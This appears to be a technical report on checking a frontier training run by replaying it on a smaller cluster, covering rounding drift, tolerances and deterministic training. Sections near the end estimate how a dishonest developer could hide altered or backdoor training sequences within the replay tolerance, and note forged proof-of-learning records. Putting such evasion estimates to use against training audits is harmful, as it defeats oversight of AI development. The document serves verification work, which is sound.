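In a typical transformer layer, the attention and feed-forward parts each begin with a column split and end with a row split, so that the first multiplication leaves its outputs on the accelerators that need them for the second. Each layer therefore has two split sums in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In a model with 128 layers, accelerators add partial results 512 times per microbatch. If they round those partial results to bfloat16 before sending them, each split also adds a rounding that an undivided sum would not have.

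Developers often also split the vocabulary across accelerators. The last layer turns scores into probabilities by dividing by a sum over every token in the vocabulary, so when the vocabulary is split, the loss itself depends on the number of ranks in the split.

An inspector that keeps the original 8-way split, as the one with 128 accelerators can, does not move any of these cuts.

### Context parallelism

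Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value, which are all short lists of numbers. To process one token, the layer compares its query with the keys of the tokens it can use, which gives a score sⱼ for each. It then takes a weighted average of their values vⱼ:

output = Σ e^(sⱼ − m) vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ − m)

Here m is the largest score, which the software subtracts to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. Both sums run over the keys, so context parallelism splits the sums across ranks, each of which holds the keys and values for only part of the text.

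Even on one accelerator, efficient attention software processes the keys in blocks. It keeps running totals for the numerator and denominator of the fraction, along with the largest score so far, m. When a new block contains a larger score, the software multiplies both totals by e^(old m − new m), which rounds them again. Moving the boundaries between blocks or ranks can therefore change how often the software rescales the totals and how it groups the additions.

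In the backward pass, a query's gradient is a sum over keys, while the gradients for a key and its value are sums over queries. Rhyner and colleagues note that the order of these sums also depends on how the ranks are arranged in the ring they use to pass pieces of text around. Context parallelism also splits the sum for each weight's gradient, as data parallelism does, because each rank has only some of the tokens.

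### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a token's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the few experts that process it. Suppose a token goes to four experts. If two of them are on the same accelerator, the software may add their outputs there before sending the result back. If all four are on different accelerators, it adds the outputs when they return.

Expert parallelism also changes how tokens are grouped in the sum for an expert's weight gradients. If two ranks each have a copy of expert 5, each adds up the contributions of its own tokens, and a collective adds the two totals. If only one rank has expert 5, tokens from both ranks go there and pass through one matrix multiplication. How the software orders the arriving tokens then affects the order of the sum.

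The method of sending tokens to experts can change the arithmetic even if the number of ranks stays the same. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that ByteDance uses to find the first operation at which two training runs differ by even one bit. They used it to trace a discrepancy in open-source training software to two ways of sending tokens, one based on all-to-all and the other on all-gather. The two methods performed the calculation differently, and the first mismatch appeared in a gradient during the backward pass.

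A tiny rounding difference can have a large effect in mixture-of-experts models. If two experts have nearly equal scores for a token, a change in the last bit of one score can send the token to the other expert.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism mostly moves whole layers between accelerators, and the accelerator that receives a layer performs the same multiplications and additions as the previous one. Zhang and colleagues therefore find that changing the number of pipeline stages does not affect the results of running a finished model. In training, however, a few sums span multiple stages or depend on the schedule.

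Each pipeline stage adds its microbatches' gradients in the order their backward passes finish. Some schedules run the backward passes in the same order as the forward passes, and others run them in reverse. If four microbatches contribute 2^24, 1, 1 and 1, adding them in reverse in 32-bit floating point gives 16,777,220 instead of 16,777,216. An inspector with fewer stages may use a different schedule, or a different number of microbatches to keep the stages busy.

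Tied embeddings are another exception. Many models use one table of weights both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. In a pipeline, the first and last stages each have a copy of this table. Each stage sums its own part of the gradient over all the microbatches, and then they add the two totals. If i₁ and i₂ are the input parts for two microbatches and o₁ and o₂ are the output parts, the pipeline computes (i₁ + i₂) + (o₁ + o₂). A single accelerator with one copy of the table would usually add both parts for one microbatch before starting the next, which gives ((o₁ + i₁) + o₂) + i₂.

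The global gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared gradients, depends on every rank in a model replica. Many developers use it to limit the size of an update. If the limit is 1 and the norm is 2, the software halves every gradient. Each rank first adds the squares for the weights it holds, and a collective then adds the ranks' totals, so the grouping of the additions depends on the pipeline and tensor splits and on how the ranks shard the gradients. A different grouping can change the last bit of the norm, and this can change the update to every weight in the model, but only when the norm is over the limit, because otherwise the software doesn't scale the gradients.

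### How collectives add

Even with the same subtotals as the original ranks, the inspector could add them in a different order. On NVIDIA accelerators, a library called NCCL usually does this addition. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how, based on the source code of version 2.19.

In a ring all-reduce, each rank receives from one neighbor and sends to the other. With four ranks, each rank divides its array into four segments. Rank A sends its first segment to B, while B sends its second to C, C sends its third to D, and D sends its fourth to A. Each rank adds its own numbers to what it receives and passes the result on. After three additions, every segment's total is complete, and the ranks pass the totals around the ring until every rank has all of them.

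The segments start at different ranks, so their sums have different orders. Suppose that for one number in each segment, the ranks again hold 2^24, 1, 1 and 1:

| Segment | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | 16,777,216 |
| Second | B, C, D, A | 16,777,220 |
| Third | C, D, A, B | 16,777,220 |
| Fourth | D, A, B, C | 16,777,216 |

The same four numbers can give different totals depending on their position in the array. The ranks still end up with identical totals, because they compute each total only once and then copy it.

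NCCL also divides the array among several parallel channels, each of which processes its part in chunks. Changing the number of channels or the chunk size can move a number into another segment. The chunk size depends partly on NCCL's transfer protocol. Each buffer slot holds 512 kilobytes in the protocol for large messages and 16 kilobytes in one of the protocols for small messages.

A reduce-scatter uses the first half of the ring all-reduce procedure. The sum for each rank's portion of the gradients finishes at that rank, so in sharded data parallelism the order of addition depends on which rank keeps which weights. Changing the number of ranks moves the boundaries between their portions.

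In a tree all-reduce, the ranks at the ends of the branches send their numbers to the ranks above them, which add their own and send the result upward. The rank at the top, called the root, completes the sum and sends it back down. If A is the root and receives the other three numbers as a subtotal of 3, the result is 16,777,220. NCCL builds the tree only between servers and links the accelerators inside each server in a chain. It uses two different trees at once to keep the network busy, so two gradients in the same array can again be added up in different orders.

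With NVIDIA's SHARP technology, accelerators send their numbers to a network switch, which adds them and returns the total. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, additions in the switches that connect NVIDIA's accelerators are deterministic on its Blackwell chips, and on the older Hopper chips with version 12.8 or later of NVIDIA's CUDA software. This helps an inspector with the same switches and the same number of accelerators. To reproduce the result, an inspector without them would have to know the order in which the switch adds the numbers.

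NCCL chooses among these methods each time it runs a collective. NVIDIA's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU-to-GPU Communication* lists the inputs to this choice, including the type of collective, the message size, the number of ranks and how the hardware is connected. From these, a cost model picks the algorithm, the protocol, the chunk size and the number of groups of threads that do the work. Users can override these choices with a plugin. When Hu and colleagues tested all-reduce on up to 16 servers, the ring was faster for large messages and the tree for small ones. A smaller cluster can therefore get a different algorithm even if the inspector installs the same version of NCCL and copies all the developer's settings. New versions can also add algorithms, as version 2.23 did with another tree method for reduce-scatter.

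Using the same number of accelerators does not guarantee the same order of additions either. Zhou and colleagues describe a production run at ByteDance whose loss depended on the type of server it ran on. NCCL had used a different tree on the other servers, which changed the results of a reduce-scatter. Engineers took three days to find the cause by hand.

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes a setting that forces the use of the ring algorithm. This removes one source of variation, but AMD warns that results can still change with the number of accelerators, since a ring of eight ranks groups the terms differently from a ring of 64.

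### Gradient buckets

Training software usually packs the gradients of several layers into a bucket and starts adding them across replicas when the bucket is full, while the backward pass continues with the remaining layers. This hides much of the communication time.

The bucket's size is the message size, so it can affect which algorithm NCCL chooses. The bucket also determines each gradient's position in the array. Suppose four ranks use a simple ring for a bucket of 400 gradients, with 100 in each segment. The 90th gradient is in the first segment, so its sum starts at rank A. If the inspector's software puts 50 more gradients ahead of it and leaves the bucket the same size, it becomes the 140th, and its sum starts at rank B. With the four numbers in the table above, the result would change from 16,777,216 to 16,777,220. Rhyner and colleagues warn that training software may rebuild its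 buckets when the number of accelerators changes.

### Why a different shape can select a different kernel

Sums are divided inside each accelerator as well as between accelerators and microbatches. Software libraries contain many kernels (programs that run on an accelerator) for the same operation, and they select one partly by the shape of the matrices.

The usual kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one of the accelerator's cores, which computes every sum in the tile from start to finish. This works well if there are enough tiles to keep the cores busy, but a 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few for a large GPU. The library may then use a "split-K" kernel, in which several cores each compute part of the same sum and combine their results.

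Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect of shape by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then doing the same with only the first row. Mathematically, the first row of the output should be the same in both cases, but some of its numbers differed by as much as 1,669. That is a tiny fraction of the running totals, which reached about a billion before positive and negative terms canceled. The multiplication was still deterministic from run to run. In another test, Thinking Machines repeated one multiplication a thousand times and got the same bits every time.

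Besides splitting the sum differently, kernels can use tiles of different sizes, or different hardware instructions that each add a small block of products in their own order. Attention kernels can also split the keys among cores when there are too few queries to keep the cores busy.

An inspector that changes the microbatch size or the tensor split changes the shapes of the matrices on each accelerator. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' finding about column splits. A column split leaves every sum whole, but each accelerator multiplies a narrower matrix, and the library may use a kernel that adds in a different order.

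Large layers are less likely to need split-K. In the example model, splitting a matrix with 16,384 outputs 8 ways gives each accelerator 2,048 outputs for each of 4,096 tokens. That makes 512 tiles, more than enough to occupy an H200's 132 cores. But a router that scores 64 experts for the same tokens has only 32 tiles, too few to occupy all the cores. An expert that receives few tokens can also have too few tiles. Since expert parallelism changes how many tokens reach an expert at once, it can change the kernel.

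Keeping the shapes the same may not be enough to reproduce the results exactly. Some software times several kernels when it starts and keeps the fastest, so small variations in speed can lead two otherwise identical runs to use different kernels. The same kernel can also behave differently on different hardware or software versions. Zhou and colleagues note that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's main matrix library, gives reproducible results only with the same version, GPU architecture and number of cores.

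### Rounding changes and changes of definition

The changes above would all disappear if every sum were exact. Other changes would remain because the smaller cluster would be computing something different. Xin (*MoE Pretraining*, 2026) calls the first kind numerical and the second definitional. Definitional changes often arise when software applies a rule separately to each rank or microbatch instead of to the whole batch.

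The inspector cannot correct a changed rule with exact addition, and a tolerance that allows for rounding may be too narrow to cover one. Xin trained small mixture-of-experts models with different layouts and compared their predictions. After eight steps, switching to per-rank rules had changed the predictions about 400 times as much as changing the layout alone.

Load balancing is a common example of a calculation that depends on how tokens are divided among ranks. Developers often add a penalty to the loss to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. One common penalty multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the router's average probability for that expert, sums the products, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. If there are two experts, and the router sends all of rank A's tokens to expert 1 and all of rank B's to expert 2, each with a probability of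 1, the experts are perfectly balanced over the whole batch and the penalty is 2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1. Calculated separately on each rank, the penalty is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2, the worst possible value. If the original run calculated it separately, an inspector that calculates it over both ranks' tokens together would train the router differently. The same problem affects a newer method that replaces the penalty with adjustments to the experts' scores, based on how many tokens each has received.

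Expert capacity limits how many tokens an expert may process. The software drops any extra tokens, which then skip that expert. Suppose each of two ranks has eight tokens for two experts, and the limit is 1.25 times an equal share. If the limit applies to each rank, an expert can take five tokens from each. If rank A sends seven tokens to expert 1 and rank B sends three, the software drops two of A's tokens. If the limit applies to the whole batch, expert 1 can take ten tokens and the software drops none. In Xin's tests with eight ranks, the per-rank limit dropped 1.8% of tokens and the whole-batch limit dropped 1.2%.

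Averaging the loss can cause a similar change even in a dense model. Suppose one microbatch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 300 tokens with an average loss of 4. The average over all tokens is 3.5, but the average of the two microbatch averages is 3. If the original software averaged the microbatch averages, the inspector would have to keep the same microbatches to get the same loss.

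Dropout sets different values to zero than in the original run unless the inspector uses each original rank's random-number state. Changing the tensor split can also change which values are dropped, because ranks need different random numbers for different parts of a layer's output but identical ones for copies of the same values.

Very short number formats make results depend on the layout in another way. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, each block of 32 numbers shares one scale, which is a power of two based on the largest number in the block. Each positive number a block can store is the scale times 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. If the largest number in a block is 4, the scale is 1 and 0.3 becomes 0.5. If the largest is 0.375, the scale is 1/16 and 0.3 becomes 4/16, or 0.25.

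Splitting a tensor can change which numbers share a block. In an undivided row of 96 numbers, the 60th is in the block that runs from 33 to 64. If two accelerators hold 48 numbers each and start their blocks at the edge of their own half, the 60th number is in a block that runs from 49 to 80. This can change its scale, and therefore the number that enters the multiplication. Adding the products exactly would not help, because the products are different. Rhyner and colleagues avoid this by assigning each number to a block according to its position in the full tensor.

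The padding that makes a vocabulary divide evenly can also depend on the tensor split. If software rounds the vocabulary up to a multiple of 128 times the number of ranks, 50,257 entries become 50,304 on one rank and 51,200 on eight. Zhou and colleagues traced a difference in loss between two tensor splits to this kind of padding.

Finally, the number of data workers can change which examples are in each batch. Suppose a dataset has eight documents and each step uses four. With two workers, the first has documents 1 to 4 and the second has 5 to 8. Each supplies two per step, so the first batch is 1, 2, 5 and 6. With four workers, each has two consecutive documents and supplies one per step, so the first batch is 1, 3, 5 and 7. Both clusters use every document once, but their weights already differ after the first step.

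## How far does a replay drift after a change of layout, and can a tolerance allow for it?

A replay on a different layout stays extremely close to the original run for the first few steps, but over a long run the two models can come to differ almost as much as if they had started from different random weights. A tolerance can allow for this drift if the inspector replays short segments, each starting from a recorded state. But any tolerance also leaves room for cheating, and a small number of altered training examples could probably go unnoticed in a long segment.

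### How fast the gap grows

Xin measured the drift in 80 training runs of small language models. The main model was a mixture-of-experts model with 25 million weights, about 10 million of them active for each token. Each run lasted 1,221 steps and covered 20 million tokens. Nine of the runs differed only in layout, with one to eight processes sharing each batch and up to four sharing the experts. They had the same initial weights, data order and batch-wide rules, and repeating a layout gave identical bits, so only the order of additions could make their results differ.

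To compare two models, Xin had both predict the next token at 16,384 places in text they had not trained on, and calculated the KL divergence between their predictions. If one model gives each token a probability p and the other gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If one model gives two tokens 50% each, the divergence is 0.02 when the other gives them 60% and 40%, and 0.29 when the other gives them 83% and 17%.

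Eight steps after a change of layout, the divergence was about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is like a probability changing from 50% to 50.005%. It was about 0.02 by step 64 and 0.280 by the end of training. A new random seed, which changes the initial weights, gave a divergence of 0.350, so changing the layout had 80% of the effect of changing the seed. The two models' top predictions agreed for 69% of tokens after the layout change, compared with 66% for a new seed.

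Between steps 8 and 64, the KL divergence doubled about every 2.5 steps. For small differences, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in probabilities, so that difference doubled about every five steps.

All eight new layouts had the same effect, as did changing one weight by the smallest possible amount or changing the number of CPU threads. The control runs in Rhyner and colleagues' CertiSum study also diverged at their first change of layout.

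### Near-ties in the router

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because rounding can decide a near-tie between two experts and so change which one the token trains. In Xin's main model, the router chooses four of 16 experts for each token, so only a near-tie between the fourth- and fifth-highest scores can change which experts are chosen.

Almost all of the first choices to change were near-ties of this kind. At step 16, a new layout had changed fewer than one routing choice in a thousand, and the typical gap between the two scores was several hundred times smaller for the changed choices than for the others. The changed choices then altered the weights, which altered more choices, including some that weren't close. By the end, 92% of routing choices differed.

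When Xin increased the number of experts from 8 to 64 without changing the model's total size, near-ties rose from 2.7% to 23% of routing choices early in training, and the share of choices that differed at the end rose from 68% to essentially 100%. But the predictions drifted no further, perhaps because many small experts are largely interchangeable.

The drift of a dense model, which has no router, depended much more on arithmetic precision than that of the mixture-of-experts model. With 32-bit numbers, changing the layout had 0.12 times the effect of changing the seed by the end of training. With 16-bit numbers, the ratio was 0.58. For the mixture-of-experts model, it was about 0.8 in both formats.

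### Changing the layout partway through

An inspector starts from a checkpoint, so the layout changes partway through the run. Xin tested this by continuing the original run on new layouts from two points. Switching at step 128, 10% of the way through, led to a final divergence of 0.12 to 0.13, about 35% of the effect of a new seed. Switching at step 1,024, 84% of the way through, led to a divergence of only 0.007, or 2% of that effect.

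Part of the reason is that the late switch left 197 steps for the gap to grow, while the early one left 1,093. But models that used a new layout from the start reached a divergence of 0.07 after 128 steps, ten times that of the late switch in fewer steps. The gap therefore seems to grow more slowly late in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny changes reliably drove training runs apart during an early "chaotic" phase, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. An inspector may therefore need shorter segments or a looser tolerance near the beginning of a run.

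These experiments were very small by current standards. Xin's largest model had 117 million weights, and the tests ran on CPUs and one small GPU, an NVIDIA T4. They did not include tensor or pipeline parallelism, NCCL, or bfloat16, which is less precise than the 16-bit format they used. The two larger models also diverged sooner than the main one, and at step 32 their gap was about a hundred times as large. An inspector therefore cannot use the step counts above to predict how quickly a model with hundreds of billions of weights would drift.

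Xin also studied only pretraining, where the data are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generates, so a rounding difference can change the training data. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs that differed only in kernel shapes and reduction order. These differences could grow until the models behaved very differently. Switching to another type of GPU could change the generated text from the first training step. An inspector can avoid part of this problem by training on the text the developer recorded instead of generating it again.

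### Why short segments are easier to judge

Xin's results also show how well a comparison can separate rounding from other changes. The table gives the divergence from the original mixture-of-experts run.

| What changed | After 8 steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 0.000000004 | 0.280 |
| Per-rank rules for load balancing or expert capacity | 0.0000017 | 0.282 |
| Order of the training data | 0.001 | 0.512 |
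| Random seed | 0.1 | 0.350 |

After eight steps, changing the data order had about 240,000 times the effect of changing the layout, but by the end of the run it had less than twice the effect. The per-rank rules were easy to distinguish from rounding after eight steps but impossible to distinguish at the end. An inspector who replayed the whole run would therefore need a tolerance wide enough to accept a run with different rules. An inspector who replayed only eight steps could set the tolerance at a hundred times the rounding effect and still reject those rules.

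*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result from repeating the training of small image classifiers. It measured error as the distance between the original and repeated weights, divided by the distance between two independently trained models. For the ResNet-20 classifier, the largest error was 0.001 when the replay restarted from the recorded weights before every step, and 0.955 when it ran all 78,000 steps without restarting. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the error for the whole run only to 0.57, while slowing training and lowering accuracy by more than a percentage point. Restarting after each pass through the data, every 390 steps, kept the error below 0.57 without those settings.

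Restarting from a checkpoint helps because it discards the drift from earlier segments. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, an inspector who replays steps 50,000 to 50,100 has to allow for only 100 steps of drift.

### Setting a tolerance from honest reruns

A tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest runs, which can appear even without a change of layout. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes three runs of a model with a billion weights, all with the same seed, code, settings and type of GPU. After one step, 93 to 96 of the model's 99 weight tensors differed, by about 2.5 millionths of their size.

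Jia and colleagues proposed setting the threshold between the largest error in an honest rerun and the distance between independently trained models. For single steps of ResNet-20, this range was 0.001 to 1, which left a lot of room for judgment. They also suggested setting the threshold to the average size of a few training updates. A developer could then skip a single average-sized step and still pass a check of that step. They partly guarded against this by checking the largest updates.

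The relative error that *SciCheck* uses avoids this problem:

error = ‖replayed end − recorded end‖ / ‖replayed end − recorded start‖

The double bars stand for the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. If a developer skipped a segment and recorded the same weights at its start and end, the error would be 1. To set the tolerance, the inspector trains a model honestly, replays segments of that run, and multiplies the largest error by ten. The inspector then replays ten segments of 50 steps each from the developer's run.

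Calibrating the tolerance on one honest run by the inspector worked well for two of the three kinds of model tested, all of which had about 500,000 weights or fewer. The third was an image classifier whose GPU operations were not reproducible, and its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the inspector's run. Because of these replays, the inspector wrongly rejected about 3% of honest runs of the classifier. It also accepted a segment in which the developer computed only the first 35 of 50 steps, because the segment's error was 0.58 and the tolerance happened to be 0.65. Calibrating on several honest runs should make the tolerance more reliable.

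An inspector who has only a small cluster cannot rerun the original layout to see how much the two layouts differ. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate the difference without that rerun, using a method designed to find mistakes in distributed training software. The method runs one training step of a small model on a single accelerator, then repeats it after randomly changing the inputs by about as much as rounding would. The resulting change in each activation and gradient shows how large a difference rounding could plausibly cause there. Finally, the method runs the distributed version and looks for larger differences.

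In tests with bfloat16, a correct tensor-parallel run differed from the single-accelerator run by about the format's rounding error, or roughly 0.4%. Two software bugs produced errors about 100 times as large. This method of comparing runs detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's training software.

An inspector could apply the same idea to a whole segment by replaying it twice, the second time with slightly altered starting weights. The distance between the two end states would estimate the honest drift at that point in training, so the tolerance could be looser early in a run and tighter later. Xin's results support this approach, because changing one weight very slightly caused the same drift as a new layout, both from the start and after each of the two switches. The change has to be large enough that converting the weights to a less precise format doesn't round it away,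 as often happened in the 16-bit runs. The second replay doubles the computation for each segment.

The comparison need not reveal the developer's weights. Shavit suggests using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the weights behind two hashes are a given distance apart.

### How a dishonest developer could use the tolerance

The distance between two checkpoints reduces billions of weights to one number. Many different checkpoints can therefore fall within the same threshold, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that other researchers have forged training records that passed proof-of-learning checks by exploiting the allowance for hardware noise. The tests of *SciCheck* included only a simple kind of fabrication, so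 they do not show whether its tolerance would stop a more careful forger.

Restarting each segment from the developer's recorded weights keeps honest drift small, but it also carries forward any deviation that the inspector has already accepted. If a developer pushes the weights in the same direction by the same small amount in each of 1,000 segments, the total is 1,000 times that amount. Honest rounding errors point in different directions, so if they are independent, they add up to only about √1,000, or 32, times the error in one segment. An inspector might be able to detect a deliberate push by checking whether the differences between the replayed and recorded weights point the same way across many segments.

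Defenders have responded by adding other tests, tightening the tolerance, or removing it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two tests. The developer commits to a random seed before training, which limits its ability to choose convenient random values afterwards. The inspector also checks whether the model temporarily performs unusually well on examples it has supposedly just seen. These tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. Srivastava and colleagues caution that models may not always show this temporary improvement.

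For a tighter tolerance, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, compare each operation separately instead of only the final result. One way to set the limits is to calculate the worst possible rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, this is approximately

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit format, the limit is about 0.00024 times the sum of their absolute values. In practice, many rounding errors cancel. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the same models honestly on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operation, and multiplied them by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

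Attacks that tried to change the models' answers without exceeding the limits all failed against the measured limits. Against a theoretical limit that assumes random rounding errors, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on a language model with 8 billion weights. All of these tests used finished models, so they do not show whether small deviations could build up over thousands of training steps. Using the method for training would also require intermediate results that developers do not normally save.

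Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance instead. The developer computes each layer in 64-bit format and rounds the result to 32-bit. If a number lies close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the developer records which way it was rounded, and the inspector copies that choice when necessary. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU for models of up to 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with an unoptimized version of the method. The inspector had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, so a dishonest developer would have little room to influence the result. The researchers did not test distributed training.

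*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) also requires an exact match, but achieves it by fixing the order of floating-point operations on every type of hardware.

### Could a few altered examples hide in the rounding noise?

The published tests do not settle this. In *SciCheck*, the inspector rejected every run with corrupted training examples, but at least 10% of the examples were corrupted in each of those runs. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a backdoor may need only a few corrupted examples.

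The example run trains on 2,048 sequences per step. For a rough estimate, suppose every sequence's gradient has the same size and rounding changes each by 1/256 of that size, or about 0.4%, the level that Jiang and colleagues measured with bfloat16. If the errors are independent, their total is √2,048 / 256, or about 0.18 times the size of one sequence's gradient. Replacing one sequence with an unrelated one removes one gradient and adds another, which changes the sum by about √2, or 1.4, times the size of one gradient. This change is eight times the total rounding error.

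However, the inspector has to set the tolerance above the noise by some margin. The table assumes a tenfold margin, as in *SciCheck*, and that rounding errors are independent from step to step and do not compound. The first three rows use the size of one sequence's gradient as the unit.

| | Replay of 1 step | Replay of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rounding noise | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Effect of replacing one sequence | 1.4 | 1.4 |
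| Tolerance | 1.8 | 18 |
| Unrelated sequences a developer could replace without exceeding the tolerance | 1 | about 150 |

In a one-step replay, the inspector would therefore catch a developer who replaced two whole sequences, but in a 100-step replay, the developer could replace about 150 of the 204,800 sequences undetected. Compounding drift would raise this number. If the replacements all pushed the weights in the same direction, as examples of the same backdoor might, about 18 would exceed the tolerance.

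Smaller edits are harder to detect. If each token contributes independently to a sequence's gradient, changing 1% of the tokens in one sequence has about a tenth of the effect of replacing all of them. The effect is then 0.14, which is less than the noise in a single step of an honest run.

The drift depends heavily on how much of the original arithmetic the inspector can preserve. If the replay matches exactly until the gradients are added in 32-bit format, and only the order of addition changes, the rounding error in the first step is tens of thousands of times smaller than with bfloat16, so a single replaced sequence would stand out clearly.

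### What matching losses show

Two runs with the same loss may still have different weights. Xin's original run and the eight runs with new layouts ended with losses between 4.576 and 4.610, runs with new seeds between 4.582 and 4.626, and runs with a new data order between 4.571 and 4.604. From the final loss alone, an inspector could not tell whether a developer had used the declared seed or data order. Even identical losses throughout a run do not prove that the weights match. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), every stored loss stayed the same in ten of 160 training runs even though the weights differed.

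Loss curves can also take a long time to reveal a serious mistake. Jiang and colleagues examined a bug that caused distributed training software to select the wrong embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. Comparing intermediate results from a single step revealed the bug in 54 seconds.

The loss from the first step of a replay is more useful than the shape of the loss curve. The developer and the inspector calculate it from the same weights and batch, so their values should agree apart from rounding. A clear mismatch means the inspector has loaded the wrong checkpoint, used different data or run different code. But this loss is an average over the whole batch, so if the developer replaced one of the example run's 2,048 sequences with one whose loss was higher by 1, it would rise by only 0.0005.

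## Can a run be trained so that it repeats exactly, even on another layout?

Developers can already train very large models so that a run repeats exactly, as long as the layout, hardware and software stay the same. This can reduce training speed by as little as 2%. Getting the same bits on a different layout is harder. The most complete method so far, which its developers tested on up to four GPUs, makes each training step about 12% to 60% slower.

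Requiring an exact match removes the tolerance that a dishonest developer could exploit. If an honest replay always gives the same bits, replacing even one of the 204,800 sequences in a 100-step segment will almost certainly change the hash of the end state.

### Repeating a run on the same layout

AMD distinguishes between seeded runs and bitwise-deterministic ones. Two seeded runs start from the same random seed and use the same settings, hardware and software. This is easy to arrange, but it doesn't control the order in which threads add numbers. For a bitwise match, the developer has to remove every source of variation.

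| What can vary between two runs | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Threads add to a shared total in the order they finish | Use kernels that add in a fixed order |
| Software times several kernels and keeps the fastest | Record the choice and reuse it |
| The matrix library has different amounts of scratch memory, which can change how it multiplies | Give it a fixed amount |
| NCCL picks a different algorithm for a collective | Force one algorithm, such as the ring |
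| The data loader delivers examples in the order they become ready | Make each batch depend only on the step number |
| Someone updates a library | Archive the exact version used |

vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives a working set of instructions for reinforcement learning with Megatron. The user turns on Megatron's deterministic mode, forces NCCL to use rings, fixes the scratch memory for NVIDIA's matrix library and forbids nondeterministic kernels. The user must also uninstall FlashAttention-3, a popular set of fast attention kernels.

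Attention is hard to make repeatable because of its backward pass, in which each query's gradient is a sum over keys. A core usually handles one block of keys, so many cores contribute to the same query's gradient. Fast kernels let each core add its part as soon as it is ready, so the order can vary. To keep it fixed, a kernel has to make the cores take turns, and cores sit idle while they wait. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the order reduced the speed of FlashAttention-3's backward pass by up to 37.9%.

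Better scheduling recovers some of the loss. Suppose four cores each hold one block of keys, and all start with the first block of queries. They finish at the same time, and three have to wait to add their results to the same total. If each core starts with a different block of queries, no two cores need the same total at once, and the order of additions for each total is still fixed. Schedules like this made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

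### Who has done it at scale

Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on 6,144 TPUs in 2022. Its developers reported that they could restart from any checkpoint and reproduce the original run bit for bit. For example, a restart from step 15,000 would reach the same state at step 17,000. They had shuffled the data in advance and stored it so that the step number alone determined each batch.

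The Chinese company Meituan trained LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion weights, on tens of thousands of accelerators in 30 days. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), all computation and communication were deterministic, and repeating any training step gave the same loss to the last bit.

Meituan's engineers had to rewrite several kernels to make this fast enough to be practical. Their attention kernel uses extra memory to collect partial gradients and adds them in a fixed order. It runs at 95% of the speed of the nondeterministic kernel and 1.6 times the speed of the earlier deterministic one. Another operation adds up gradients that belong to the same entry of a tensor. Its default version did the additions in sequence on one core, which could make it 50 times slower. The engineers divided the additions among all the cores in a fixed hierarchy,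 and the new version was as fast as the nondeterministic one.

They also had to change how the optimizer undoes an update. To save time, LongCat-Flash's pipeline schedule updates the weights before it finishes checking the gradients, and reverses the update if the check fails. Subtracting the update would not always restore the old weight. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting 1 then gives 16,777,215. The engineers therefore kept a copy of the previous values and restored them from it.

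DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V4 (2026) also describes deterministic training kernels. In October 2026, Aithal, Harper and colleagues at NVIDIA published *Scale Bitwise-Deterministic Pretraining with NVIDIA Megatron Core*, which describes a method for the core of NVIDIA's training library. Rhyner and colleagues list the method's overhead as 2% for training in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. It guarantees bitwise-identical results only if the parallel configuration stays the same.

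In the example run on 8,192 accelerators, even 2% equals the work of about 160 accelerators, more than the inspector's whole cluster of 128. But developers have their own reasons to want determinism. If a run is deterministic, any difference between two repetitions must come from a software bug or a hardware fault. Zhou and colleagues use bitwise comparison to debug training at ByteDance, and Meituan wanted small experiments to give results consistent with the full run.

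### Can every component stay deterministic?

One nondeterministic kernel is enough to break an exact match, and training software changes constantly. An engineer might install a new library version mid-run without noticing that one of its kernels now adds numbers in whatever order its threads finish. The loss curve would look normal. A skeptic could doubt that a large developer can keep every component deterministic through months of updates.

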